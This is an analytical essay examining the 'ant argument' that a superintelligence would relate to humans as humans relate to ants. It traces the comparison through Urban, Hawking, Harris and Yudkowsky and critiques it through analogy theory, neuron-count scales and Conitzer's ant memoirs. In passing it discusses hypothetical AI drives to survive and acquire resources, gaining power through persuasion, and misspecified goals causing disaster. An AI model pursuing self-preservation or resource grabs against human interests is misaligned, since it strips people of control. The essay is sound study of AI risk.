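# The Ant Argument about Superintelligence and the Charge That It Is Circular

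## The comparison between humans and ants

The ant argument is a family of arguments based on the claim that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any person at almost every kind of intellectual work, would be to humans as humans are to ants. People who make this comparison usually conclude that humans could not understand the machine or could not count on it to care about them. Critics reply that the reasoning begins with a machine that is already superintelligent and so leaves out how one would come to exist. It is not known who coined the name "ant argument".

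Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a typical version of the comparison in a 2025 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. When people put up a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be, he said, "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper." The builders in this example need not hate the ants or even know they are there. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes the line in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* and explains Yudkowsky's point that the machines would not set out to kill anybody, but people would be too puny for them to consider. Newport himself objects that Yudkowsky never explains how anyone would build such machines.

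### Three terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program doesn't qualify because it outperforms people at only one game. The definition doesn't specify how large the advantage must be, so a machine could meet it even if the gap between the machine and a person were much smaller than the gap between a person and an ant.

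Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successors, which then make further improvements. For example, a system might find a better way to train AI, and the resulting successor might find an even better way.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, which may not lead to an explosion. If each round yields less improvement than the one before, the process can run for years without producing one.

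### How the comparison spread

The origin of the comparison is unclear. *People vs. ants*, an undated blog post, treats the comparison as a familiar idea from science fiction and futurism, and calls it absurd.

Tim Urban developed the comparison at length in the second part of a 2015 essay on AI for his blog, Wait But Why. He pictured the range of biological intelligence as a staircase and asked readers to imagine machines on the steps above the human one. A machine two steps up would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees. A machine on the second-to-highest step "would be to us as we are to ants", and could spend years trying and failing to teach people the simplest part of what it knew.

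That was in January. In October of the same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions on Reddit, a discussion site, including one from a teacher whose students kept bringing up the Terminator films. Hawking replied that the real risk is competence, not malice. He gave the example of a person who runs a hydroelectric project and has to flood an anthill. That person probably doesn't hate ants, but it is "too bad for the ants". UPI (2015) was among the outlets that carried the reply, and the physicist Max Tegmark (2015) reproduced it in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, along with Hawking's other answers on the subject.

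The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris made the same point to a much larger audience in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk he gave at a TED conference in June 2016. The recording has since passed six million views. Harris said that people do not hate ants and sometimes take care to step over them on the pavement. But when ants get in the way of something people want, such as a building like the one he was speaking in, he said "we annihilate them without a qualm." Tucker Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, relayed the comparison to readers of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

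The investor Brad Feld wrote about the comparison in August 2016, after using it in a talk in Minneapolis, and says he first saw it in Urban's essay. Unlike the others who use it, he describes himself as "very optimistic about the superintelligence". He used the ants to explain the relationship simply, without a particular outcome in mind, and ended by asking readers to help him think it through.

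Hawking's dam, Harris's building and Yudkowsky's skyscraper are all construction projects. This suits their point because a builder's purpose has nothing to do with the ants, which happen to live on the site. Related comparisons use chimpanzees, gorillas or goldfish instead of ants.

### Three claims under one comparison

Urban's essay also uses a skyscraper, but to illustrate what a lesser mind can understand. He writes that a chimpanzee can become familiar with a skyscraper but will never grasp that humans built it. Yudkowsky uses his skyscraper to illustrate what a greater mind would care about. Both men also assume something about how far apart the two minds are. A person can accept one of these three claims and reject the others.

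The gap claim is that a superintelligence would surpass humans in ability by as much as humans surpass ants. Urban makes it most directly. He argues that the distance from chimpanzee to human is tiny on the full range of possible intelligence, yet it is enough to put skyscrapers beyond the chimpanzee's understanding. A machine only slightly above humans would therefore already be beyond our understanding, and the range continues upward from there. Harris argues in much the same way. He compares John von Neumann (a mathematician famous among his colleagues for his quickness), an ordinary person and a chicken, and says that the spectrum of intelligence very likely extends much further than anyone now conceives. Hawking uses ants to illustrate the danger, but for the size of the gap he says that machine intelligence may exceed ours "by more than ours exceeds that of snails."

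In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis compares humans with future machines by using a number instead of an animal. De Garis, a computer scientist who directed an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China, expects this century's technology to allow machines with mental capacities "trillions of trillions of times above the human level". He calls them artilects, short for artificial intellects, and predicts a bitter political conflict over whether to build them. There is no agreed scale on which one mind has a trillion times the intelligence of another, so his figure is not a measurement. Urban's staircase has the same weakness. He treats two steps above humans as equal to the distance between humans and chimpanzees, but nothing in biology fixes the height of steps that no animal occupies. Both comparisons convey only that the gap is very large, and the ant comparison conveys this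 about as well.

The source of the supposed large gap matters to the charge of circularity. Urban and Hawking both attribute the gap to an intelligence explosion. Hawking thinks the explosion would start once an AI is better than humans at designing AI and can improve itself without their help, and that it may ultimately produce machines that surpass us as we surpass snails. Urban suggests that a machine might take years to climb from the chimpanzee's step to the next one, but only hours per step once it was two steps above us, and that by ten steps above us it might be climbing four steps every second. On this account, the ant-sized gap appears only after the machine has already improved itself a great deal, and neither writer gives someone who doubts the explosion a separate reason to expect the gap.

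Urban's timetable was also much faster than most specialists expected. According to Wait But Why, the median respondent in Vincent Müller and Bostrom's 2013 survey of AI experts gave a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75 percent chance within thirty. These are old opinions about an event nobody had seen, so they are weak evidence of how fast it would happen, but they do show that an ascent in hours and seconds was not the consensus view among the experts surveyed.

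Harris depends less on the intelligence explosion. He mentions it and credits Good with the phrase, but he also says that the rate of progress does not matter, since any progress will eventually lead to superintelligence if people keep going. His other argument is about speed. Imagine a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he says, so in one week the machine would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work (a million weeks is a little over 19,000 years). Harris takes the factor of a million straight from the hardware, which is a generous assumption, because faster circuits do not guarantee faster thinking. Still, he is trying to establish an enormous difference in ability without assuming a higher kind of mind.

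Harris moves straight from the speed example to the incomprehension claim, that humans could not understand a superintelligence, its plans or its reasons. He asks how we could understand, let alone constrain, a mind making that sort of progress. But the obstacle in his example is that there would be too much work for humans to read. Each piece would be the sort of thing a good researcher produces, and a patient human reader could presumably follow any given page.

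Urban means something stronger, because he distinguishes speed from quality and holds that quality is what counts. He says that a chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster still could not, in ten years, assemble an intricate model with a set of custom tools, which a person can do in a few hours. The chimpanzee lacks the mental equipment for language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning. In the same way, humans would lack the equipment to follow a machine on the higher steps of intelligence, even if it tried to explain itself. By this standard, Harris's tireless researchers would be our peers with much more time to work, so the comparison with ants would not apply to them.

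Feld makes the incomprehension claim from the ant's side of the comparison. Seen from the ground, humans are giant outside forces that an ant cannot picture and cannot communicate with, and it spends its life in their shadow until, now and then, one of them changes its world. He notices a limit in the other direction as well: however much he reads about ants, he cannot identify with them or bring them into his society. (Conitzer has since turned the relation around, in a chapter of imagined memoirs by humans who serve the interests of ants.)

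The indifference claim is that a superintelligence would give human interests as little weight as humans give those of ants. Yudkowsky, Hawking and Harris all make it, with different degrees of confidence. In Newport's summary of the interview, Yudkowsky thinks that everyone is doomed once such systems exist. Harris says that the machines "could treat us with similar disregard". Hawking explicitly limits the claim to machines whose goals are not aligned with ours, and he ends by urging people not to put humanity in the position of the ants, which only makes sense if that position is avoidable. In answer to another question, he says that human-level AI, when it comes, will probably be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and a machine in the best case would hardly be indifferent to us.

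Low regard alone would not be enough to cause harm. In Harris's version, people usually leave ants alone and kill them only when their presence seriously conflicts with a human goal. The indifference claim therefore needs a reason to expect conflict, which the skyscraper example does not provide but Hawking does. Following the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, he says that a very intelligent machine will probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal, and that this can cause problems for the humans whose resources it takes. Because this argument is about goals in general, it would apply even to a machine only moderately more capable than its makers. The ant comparison makes the argument more vivid but adds little support.

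People also treat ants in more varied ways than the construction projects suggest. Feld lists keeping ant farms, riding a bicycle over an ant hill, calling the exterminator about a trail of ants across the kitchen, and coexisting peacefully with ants on forty acres of land. *People vs. ants* objects that biologists would flock to talk to ants if ants could speak. This is a good reply to the claim that a superintelligence would find humans too dull to speak to, but a weaker one to Hawking, because his dam-builder could be fascinated by ants and still flood the valley.

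The incomprehension claim is hard to reconcile with the indifference claim, though both use the same image. Urban concludes from his staircase that "there is no way to know what ASI will do" (ASI is his abbreviation for artificial superintelligence), and that anyone who pretends otherwise has not understood the idea. If he is right, nobody can know whether the machine would be indifferent to people or kind to them. Hawking has to assume that humans can work out at least the outline of the machine's motives to predict a flooded anthill, and he does assume this when he borrows from Omohundro. Urban departs from his own conclusion later in the essay. He reports that the experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey, asked about the effect of human-level AI, gave on average a 52 percent chance of a good or extremely good outcome and a 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad one, and he guesses that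 a neutral outcome would be even less likely for superintelligence.

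## The argument set out premise by premise

The people who compare superintelligent machines with humans, and humans with ants, rarely write out their reasoning in steps. With M standing for the machine, the steps are these:

1. There will be a machine, M.
2. M will exceed humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed ants.
3. Ants cannot understand humans, and humans give the interests of ants little weight.
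4. Therefore, humans could not understand M, and M would give human interests little weight.

Premise 2 is the gap claim. The conclusion combines the incomprehension claim with the indifference claim, and each rests on the matching half of premise 3. Someone who thinks people care about ants more than premise 3 implies can reject the indifference claim and still accept the incomprehension claim.

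The conclusion does not follow from the premises as stated. Premise 3 is about humans and ants, the conclusion is about M and humans, and no premise connects the two pairs. The missing premise is a general rule that whenever one being exceeds another by as much as humans exceed ants, the lesser being cannot understand the greater, and the greater gives the lesser's interests little weight. Adding this rule makes the argument valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if the premises are. But the rule covers every possible pair of minds, and the argument's only evidence for it is the single pair of humans and ants.

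Aristotle called this pattern the argument from example. He illustrated it with Thebes's war against its neighbours, the Phocians, which was an evil for the Thebans. From this he inferred that fighting one's neighbours is an evil, and then that it would be an evil for Athens to fight its neighbour Thebes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes the pattern as a generalization from a single case followed by a deduction. The deduction is valid, so any weakness is in the generalization. The ant argument makes a large generalization, from two kinds of animal to a machine that does not exist.

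### The conditional and categorical readings

On the conditional reading, the ant argument shows only that if a machine were as far above humans as humans are above ants, humans could not understand it or count on its regard. The argument no longer needs premise 1, and premise 2 becomes part of the description of M instead of a prediction. Only premise 3 and the general rule still have to be defended.

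On the categorical reading, the argument is a reason to believe that a superintelligence will exist. This reading needs premise 1, but facts about how people treat ants cannot show that anybody will build a machine of any particular kind. Support for premise 1 has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of progress in computing or an account of how AI systems might build better ones.

People often take premise 1 for granted. In *Ants and the Superintelligence* (2016), Feld writes of how humans "will" relate to the superintelligence, as if its arrival were settled. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly reports that the question he hears most often after his talks is whether computers will become so much smarter than people that they take all the jobs and resources and humans go extinct. Most of that question is about premise 1, which the ant comparison does not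 address. Yudkowsky's prediction of doom is conditional on such systems existing, and Newport's objection that no explanation is given of how they would be built concerns premise 1. Harris, however, supports the premise separately by arguing that any rate of progress eventually leads to superintelligence.

A conditional conclusion can still be useful. People who live below a dam would want to know if an engineer had shown that a failure would flood their valley, even though this doesn't show that the dam will fail. How much they should worry depends on how likely the dam is to fail, which has to be calculated separately.

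Premise 1 also becomes harder to support as premise 2 becomes stronger. A machine could be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition without being as far ahead as M. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book that describes a sequence of stages. A machine first reaches the level of an individual human, later matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and might finally become a "strong superintelligence", vastly beyond that combined level. M presumably belongs towards the end of this sequence, so good evidence that machines will reach the first stage would leave most of the distance to M unexplained.

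### What makes an analogy strong or weak

An argument from analogy compares a source, which people know something about, with a target, which they want to know about. The two are alike in some respects and the source has another feature, so the target probably has that feature or a similar one. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way about life on other planets. Like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons, so he thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too have inhabitants.

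The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Relations across the columns are similarities between the two cases. Relations down a column are the connections, within one case, between one feature and another. The ant argument looks like this in her format:

| | Source: humans and ants | Target: M and humans |
|---|---|---|
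| Similarity | Humans greatly exceed ants in intelligence | M greatly exceeds humans in intelligence (assumed) |
| Understanding | Ants cannot understand humans | Humans could not understand M (inferred) |
| Regard | Humans give ants' interests little weight | M would give human interests little weight (inferred) |

Reid's argument drew on several similarities that astronomers had observed. The ant argument has only one, stated in premise 2, and nobody has observed it because no M exists.

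A longer list of similarities would not necessarily help, because a similarity counts only if it is relevant to the feature being inferred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Having the same colour is logically similar to being congruent. If one swan has the same colour as a second, and the second has the same colour as a third, then the first has the same colour as the third. The same holds for congruent lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent lines do too, because the logical similarity has nothing to do with flocking.

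Hesse's test of relevance requires that the shared features and the inferred feature be causally connected in the source, and that there be no compelling reason to deny the same sort of connection in the target. This is a little too strict. Mathematicians use good analogies that involve no causes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, predicted from them that metal points would attract lightning, and proposed an experiment to check, though he knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and the attraction. The philosopher Paul Bartha replaced Hesse's test with two looser conditions, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The known similarities must have a clear connection to the inferred one in the source, and no critical difference may stop the same connection from holding in the target.

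Under Bartha's conditions, the indifference claim depends on why people disregard ants. People who flood an anthill might disregard the ants because ants are so much less intelligent, but also because ants are tiny and easy to overlook, aren't needed, or can't complain. Premise 2 carries only the difference in intelligence over to M and humans. If people disregard ants mainly because they don't notice them, the analogy does little to show that a machine would disregard the people who built it and talk to it every day.

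The incomprehension claim has a similar problem. Ants may fail to understand humans because the gap is so wide, or because they lack language and abstract thought. If the second explanation is right, they could not understand the plans of any planner, however modest. Humans have both abilities, and if these make people universal learners, able to grasp anything that someone can explain, the difference is critical. Hesse's own example of a critical difference is the theory of heat conduction, which scientists developed by comparing heat with a flowing fluid. Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow. The fact that humans have language and ants do not might likewise make the ant analogy unacceptable.

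An analogy also needs to be better the more it has to prove. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected Reid's argument because people knew so little about the planets. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found the same argument "suggestive", because Reid concluded so little from it. People know even less about M than Mill's contemporaries knew about Mars, so the safest conclusions are the modest ones. Charles Darwin claimed only that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", enough to justify looking further. The ant comparison can meet that standard. Hawking's dam gives someone who assumed that a machine would have to hate people to harm them good reason to reconsider, but no way to estimate how likely the harm is.

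John Norton, another philosopher of science, thinks that no general rules for analogies will ever work and that each good analogy depends on some fact that covers both cases. Galileo inferred that the moon had mountains when he saw points of light on its dark part, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. The inference worked because light and shadow behave the same way on the moon as on Earth. The ant argument would need a regularity in how minds of very different ability deal with each other. People can look for one without waiting for M, by studying how humans relate to chimpanzees, dogs or fish. But humans are the more intelligent party in each pair, so any pattern might be a fact about humans rather than about intelligence.

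### What "by as much as" could mean

Premise 2 sounds like a measurement, and its meaning depends on the kind of scale behind it. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing positions in a race, which don't show how far ahead the winner was. An interval scale also gives meaningful differences. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, so we can say that one plank is twice as long as another.

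We need at least an interval scale to say that M exceeds humans "by as much as" humans exceed ants, and a ratio scale to say that it exceeds them "as many times over". With an ordinal scale, we can say only that M ranks above humans and humans above ants.

Neuron counts are on a ratio scale, so they can show how much depends on the choice. A popular figure for the ant, which NeuWrite San Diego (2019) gives, is about 250,000 neurons. The usual figure for a human, as in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, is 86 billion. If *a* is the ant's count, *h* the human's and *m* the machine's, there are two ways to make the gaps equal:

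- **Equal ratio:** *m*/*h* = *h*/*a*, so *m* = *h*²/*a*. A human has 344,000 times as many neurons as an ant, so M has 344,000 times as many as a human, or about 30 quadrillion.
- **Equal difference:** *m* − *h* = *h* − *a*, so *m* = 2*h* − *a*. A human has 85,999,750,000 more neurons than an ant, so M has that many more than a human, or about 172 billion.

The first calculation gives M as many neurons as all the people in a fair-sized city combined, while the second gives it only about twice as many as one person. The second result also stays almost the same for any small animal we start from, such as an ant, a snail or a flea, because *a* is negligible beside *h*.

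Neither starting figure is secure. Rebekah Keating Godfrey and Wulfila Gronenberg counted the brain cells of several ant species by dissolving each brain into a liquid, staining the cell nuclei, counting the nuclei in a small sample and scaling up. In *Ant brains*, they give a range of roughly 50,000 to 150,000 for ants, well below the popular figure. Stolte (2021), in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, reports Gronenberg's estimate of about 90,000 for a desert harvester ant.

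The human figure is uncertain too. The mathematician Alain Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces the figure of 86 billion neurons to a study of four brains, all from men. A sample that small narrows the average for men only to between 73 and 99 billion. The only other study he found used five brains from elderly women and implies an average between about 61 and 73 billion. He found no clear explanation for the difference.

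| Figures used | Ant | Human | M, equal ratio | M, equal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular figures | 250,000 | 86 billion | 30 quadrillion (344,000 times human) | 172 billion (twice human) |
| Harvester ant | 90,000 | 86 billion | 82 quadrillion (956,000 times) | 172 billion (twice) |
| Highest ant count, lowest human | 150,000 | 61 billion | 25 quadrillion (407,000 times) | 122 billion (twice) |
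| Lowest ant count, highest human | 50,000 | 99 billion | 196 quadrillion (1.98 million times) | 198 billion (twice) |

Correcting the counts changes the ratio by a factor of less than six, while the choice between a ratio and a difference changes the size of M by a factor of more than 170,000. More accurate biological counts would therefore do little to settle what premise 2 means.

There is no obvious way to choose between equal differences and equal ratios. Equal ratios become equal differences on a logarithmic scale, which measures numbers as powers of ten. On that scale, the popular figures are evenly spaced, with the ant at 5.4, the human at 10.9 and the machine with 30 quadrillion neurons at 16.5. Nobody has shown that ability rises in proportion to the number of neurons, or that it rises with the logarithm of that number. Equal gaps in ability would give a machine with twice the human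 count in the first case and 30 quadrillion neurons in the second.

It probably does neither, because neuron count is a poor measure of ability, though a better one than brain size. A sea hare, a giant slug, has a much bigger brain than a fruit fly but only 18,000 neurons to the fly's 100,000 or so, according to Stolte. Yet the fruit fly has about twice as many brain cells as one of the ants that Godfrey and Gronenberg studied, though the ant is about thirteen times as heavy. They think this is mainly because flying takes a lot of fast visual processing, and worker ants don't fly. Likewise, *Arthropod spatial cognition* lists 1.2 million neurons for a cockroach and about 810,000 for a worker honeybee, which is known for its navigation.

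Elephants are an even more awkward case. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, about three times the human average. That is far more than the 172 billion of the equal-difference machine, yet nobody thinks that humans are to elephants as ants are to humans. Most of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, where they may serve specialized control of sensation and movement. Only about 6 billion are elsewhere in its brain, while a human has about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex alone. The neurons' location and function clearly matter more than their total number, and a computer has no biological neurons to count.

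Without a better measure, premise 2 amounts to the claim that M will rank far above humans, with no way to specify how far. This also weakens the general rule, which applies whenever one being exceeds another "by as much as" humans exceed ants, because nobody can tell when that condition is met.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Even an ordinal claim assumes that minds can be ranked in a single order, which Kelly denies. He says people imagine intelligence as if it were loudness in decibels, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius at the loud end, and plenty of room for something louder. He calls this picture a myth and compares it to the old ladder of evolution, on which fish lead to mammals and mammals to humans. Every living species comes from the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so a disk with all of today's species around the rim is more accurate.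 Kelly asks how anyone would rank animals as different as a dolphin, an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which is far beyond any human's ability. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

Kelly's comparison with evolution proves less than he wants, because cheetahs and snails have been evolving for equally long and cheetahs are still faster. His list of animals is more persuasive, but it shows only that some pairs are hard to rank. If "smarter than humans" were meaningless, "smarter than clams" would be too. But it is easy to say that dolphins and gorillas are both smarter than clams, which are on the rim of his disk, though it may be impossible to say which of the two is smarter.

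Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A being may be good at some goals in some environments and hopeless at others, and there are so many goals and environments that no single way of weighting them is right. Suppose a machine scores 90 at mathematics and 10 at handling objects, while a person scores 40 at each. If the two skills count equally, the machine has the higher average, 50 to 40. If handling objects counts three times as much, the person has the higher average, 40 to 30. Neither weighting is a mistake, and real minds have many more than two skills.

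IQ tests do not solve the problem. Language models can already score above the human average, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it would plainly be wrong to conclude that these models have human-level general intelligence. At best, IQ scores correlate with certain broader abilities in humans, and there is no reason to expect the same correlation in a machine. They also point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless there is some quantity that grows, so anyone who describes an intelligence explosion as a rising curve needs to say what that quantity is.

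Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be what they call strange intelligence, which combines superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman performance in others, and sometimes mixes great insight with surprising errors in a single area. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who says that today's chatbots already far surpass people in some respects but struggle with tasks as basic as counting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that people will probably keep an advantage somewhere as long as machines and brains work differently, and that a mixed system is therefore much more likely than one that outperforms humans at virtually everything.

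This is a forecast, and it does not follow from the point about scales. A machine could be ahead of humans in every area even if the areas couldn't be combined into one score, just as one athlete can beat another in all ten events of a decathlon before anyone adds up the points. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, which can be judged without a single scale, but Premise 2 needs one because it compares the sizes of two gaps.

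Sceptics also cannot dismiss a strange intelligence by pointing to its silly mistakes. An image-recognition system, for example, can badly mislabel a picture that researchers have altered in ways no person would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They hold that an isolated mistake, even one a child would avoid, is compatible with outstanding ability overall.

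Their account also suggests another argument for the incomprehension claim. They say that people find it hard even to understand the goals of an octopus, because its life and nervous system are so unlike ours, and that AI is stranger still. Someone could accept this without believing that AI is above us at all, in which case the octopus would be a better comparison than the ant.

### The abilities that confer power

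A defender of the ant argument can give up the single scale and reply that M doesn't need to be better than humans at everything, only at whatever gives one party power over another, such as planning, engineering, persuasion and strategy. Humans have this kind of power over ants without being better at everything. Ants follow trails and coordinate their work by smell, and have around 400 genes for different odour receptors, possibly the most of any insect, according to NeuWrite San Diego. People can't organize themselves by scent this way, but the ability doesn't stop them from destroying anthills when they build, just as a squirrel's memory for acorns doesn't stop them from cutting down its tree.

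Kelly concedes much of this. He expects AI systems to exceed humans in many dimensions and denies only that any one of them will do everything better. He notes that after two hundred years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. That is true, but a bulldozer can push harder than any person even though it can't thread a needle. He also argues that a general-purpose mind cannot outperform specialized ones, because every engineering design involves trade-offs. Even if he is right, this limits general machines only in relation to specialized machines. A general system could lose at chess to a dedicated chess program and still beat every human player.

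A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten sensibly argues that disputes about whether intelligence is one thing are a bad reason to doubt that AI can become more intelligent. But AI could become more intelligent without an intelligence explosion, so the reply about power does not support premise 1.

Anyone making this reply also needs to say which abilities confer power, and intelligence may be only part of what is required. Kelly argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A machine might likewise need money, equipment and people willing to act for it before its intelligence gave it much power. Persuasion could secure some of these, which is a reason to rank it high among the abilities that confer power.

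If M is a strange intelligence, people might also have a defence that ants lack, because they could look for its blind spots and exploit them. Researchers already search for inputs that mislead image-recognition systems, whereas ants do not study human optical illusions. The ant comparison leaves out this difference, which bears directly on who would have power over whom.

With the reply built in, premise 2 becomes the claim that M will exceed humans in the abilities that confer power, by enough that humans could not stop it. This version is clearer than the original because it doesn't require a common scale or any measurement of ants. It is also enough to make M's attitude to human interests a serious concern. But it gives no reason to think that M would be incomprehensible, since humans could still understand a being they were unable to beat. For example, a chess grandmaster will defeat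 a good club player almost every time, but the club player can usually follow the explanation afterwards.

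## Whether humans could understand a superintelligence

A club player who loses to a grandmaster still understands the game. The incomprehension claim is that people would lack even this much understanding with a superintelligence. But "understand" covers at least four things here, and a person can lack one of them and have the rest. People might be unable to predict what the system will do next. They might be unable to follow its reasons for acting. They might lack the concepts needed to state those reasons, as someone with no idea of interest can't follow a banker's account of a loan. Or they might be unable to foresee the state of the world that the system's actions eventually bring about.

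The Game of Life, a simulation that the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, is a clear example of how people can understand each move without being able to predict the outcome. Each cell on a grid lives or dies by a simple rule, so anyone can work out the next step. But often the only way to find out what pattern the grid will end up in is to run the simulation.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

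By contrast, a grandmaster who plays a modern chess engine can predict with great confidence who will win, but not what the engine will do on move twenty. The Elo rating system, which chess players use to measure strength, gives a player's expected score from the difference in ratings alone, without reference to individual moves. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 400-point advantage gives an expected score of 0.91, and an 800-point advantage gives 0.99.

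The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a smarter system's decisions must remain unpredictable, because anyone who could predict all of them could make the same decisions and would then be as smart as the system. This argument shows only that a less intelligent observer couldn't predict every decision, so some may still be predictable. For example, a beginner at chess can predict a much stronger player's move when that player has only one legal move.

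Predicting that the engine will win requires knowing its goal, which its programmers chose and the rules of chess define. If an equally strong engine had been built for an unknown purpose, such as losing quickly or arranging its pawns in a pattern, an observer would have no idea how the game would end. Even the prediction that the engine will win is loose, because it covers an enormous number of final positions. Similarly, the prediction that a superintelligence will achieve its aims is only as informative as our knowledge of those aims.

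This partly reconciles Urban's view that nobody can know what a superintelligence will do with Hawking's warning about the flooded anthill. Hawking needs to be right about the machine's goals, not its moves, and whether people should fear the outcome depends on those goals.

### Minds closed to some ideas

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the best-known argument that some ideas are beyond human understanding. In a 1989 paper on consciousness, he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property or theory. Closure depends on the kind of mind, so a monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and humans may be able to grasp things that a monkey cannot. A property can be real even if it is closed to a mind. Electrons, for example, existed long before any animal could think of them. McGinn suggests that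 humans are closed to the property of the brain that explains consciousness. He thinks this property is entirely natural and that a different kind of mind might understand it easily.

If McGinn is right that cognitive closure is possible, a superintelligence might have concepts that humans could never acquire. But it is hard to tell whether a problem is closed to us or merely very hard, because in both cases clever people try for decades without solving it.

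Yampolskiy argues that an explanation of a complex AI system's decision can be fully accurate or simple enough for a person to understand, but not both. The complete account of why a neural network gave a certain answer involves billions of numbers, and any summary short enough to read leaves some of them out. This is true, but an engineer's explanation of why a bridge stands also leaves out its atoms, and people still find it satisfactory. A summary is dangerous only if it leaves out something that would have changed the listener's mind. Yampolskiy shows that people will never have the whole explanation, but not that they cannot have a good one. His argument also applies to networks that are no smarter than we are, so it doesn't establish much about what would be special about a superintelligence.

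In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks how anyone could give sensible instructions to a machine whose options no human could have imagined. Because no human can give an example of such an option, he turns the ant comparison around and imagines that ants had somehow made humans want whatever the ants wanted, as defined by the ants' own concepts. He describes what might follow in a series of short memoirs by the humans who serve the ants.

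In one memoir, humans run vast anteater farms. They feel deep satisfaction whenever they spear an anteater near an ant colony, so they breed anteaters, drop them next to the ants one at a time, and kill them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first, which saddens the humans, but this method gives them the most satisfaction on average. It leaves the ants worse off than if there were no humans.

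AI researchers tell many stories about instructions that go wrong, such as the one about a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into paperclips. A person who hears that story can foresee the disaster and explain afterwards what was wrong with the instruction. The ants can do neither, because they have no concept of a farm. They could not have forbidden anteater farms in advance, and nobody could explain the farms to them later. Conitzer suspects that we would be in the same position and might never be able to understand what had happened to us.

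The natural remedy is to permit only actions that the ants would recognize. In another memoir, the humans work under this rule when a fungus starts killing the colonies. They have studied infectious disease and soon identify the cause. They steer infected ants away from the nest and keep the others from following, which ants can recognize. But the rule forbids an antifungal treatment because ants could not understand it, and many colonies collapse. Conitzer also tries a version in which the humans may only pass on information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain disease, and colonies collapse again.

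The two memoirs form a dilemma. If the ants let the humans act in ways that ants cannot understand, the ants can't rule out the farms. If they don't, the ants die of something the humans could probably have treated.

Unlike the ants, people could get around the second half by judging some of a superintelligence's proposals by their outcomes, without understanding the reasons. Many patients take an antifungal without knowing what it does to a fungus, because doctors have tried it on other people and most of them recovered. But the trial has to measure the right thing. Ants who counted dead anteaters would have judged the farms a success. Trials also don't help with steps that nobody can undo or whose effects take a century to appear.

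Conitzer acknowledges that his stories depend on the ants being fundamentally unable to understand events. A superintelligence might be only a little ahead of us, so that a very talented person could almost reach its level in any one subject after a lifetime of study. Humans could then still usefully weigh in on its decisions. He finds it implausible that humans are already near the limit of possible intelligence, since they appeared so recently. He has more sympathy for the idea that language and culture let human understanding keep growing, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond it. As evidence to the contrary, he cites quantum physics, which physicists still don't understand well intuitively after a century. This example doesn't clearly support either side, because physicists may lack an intuitive picture of the theory but can still calculate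 with it and design lasers, while ants can do nothing comparable with a theory of disease.

### Universal explainers

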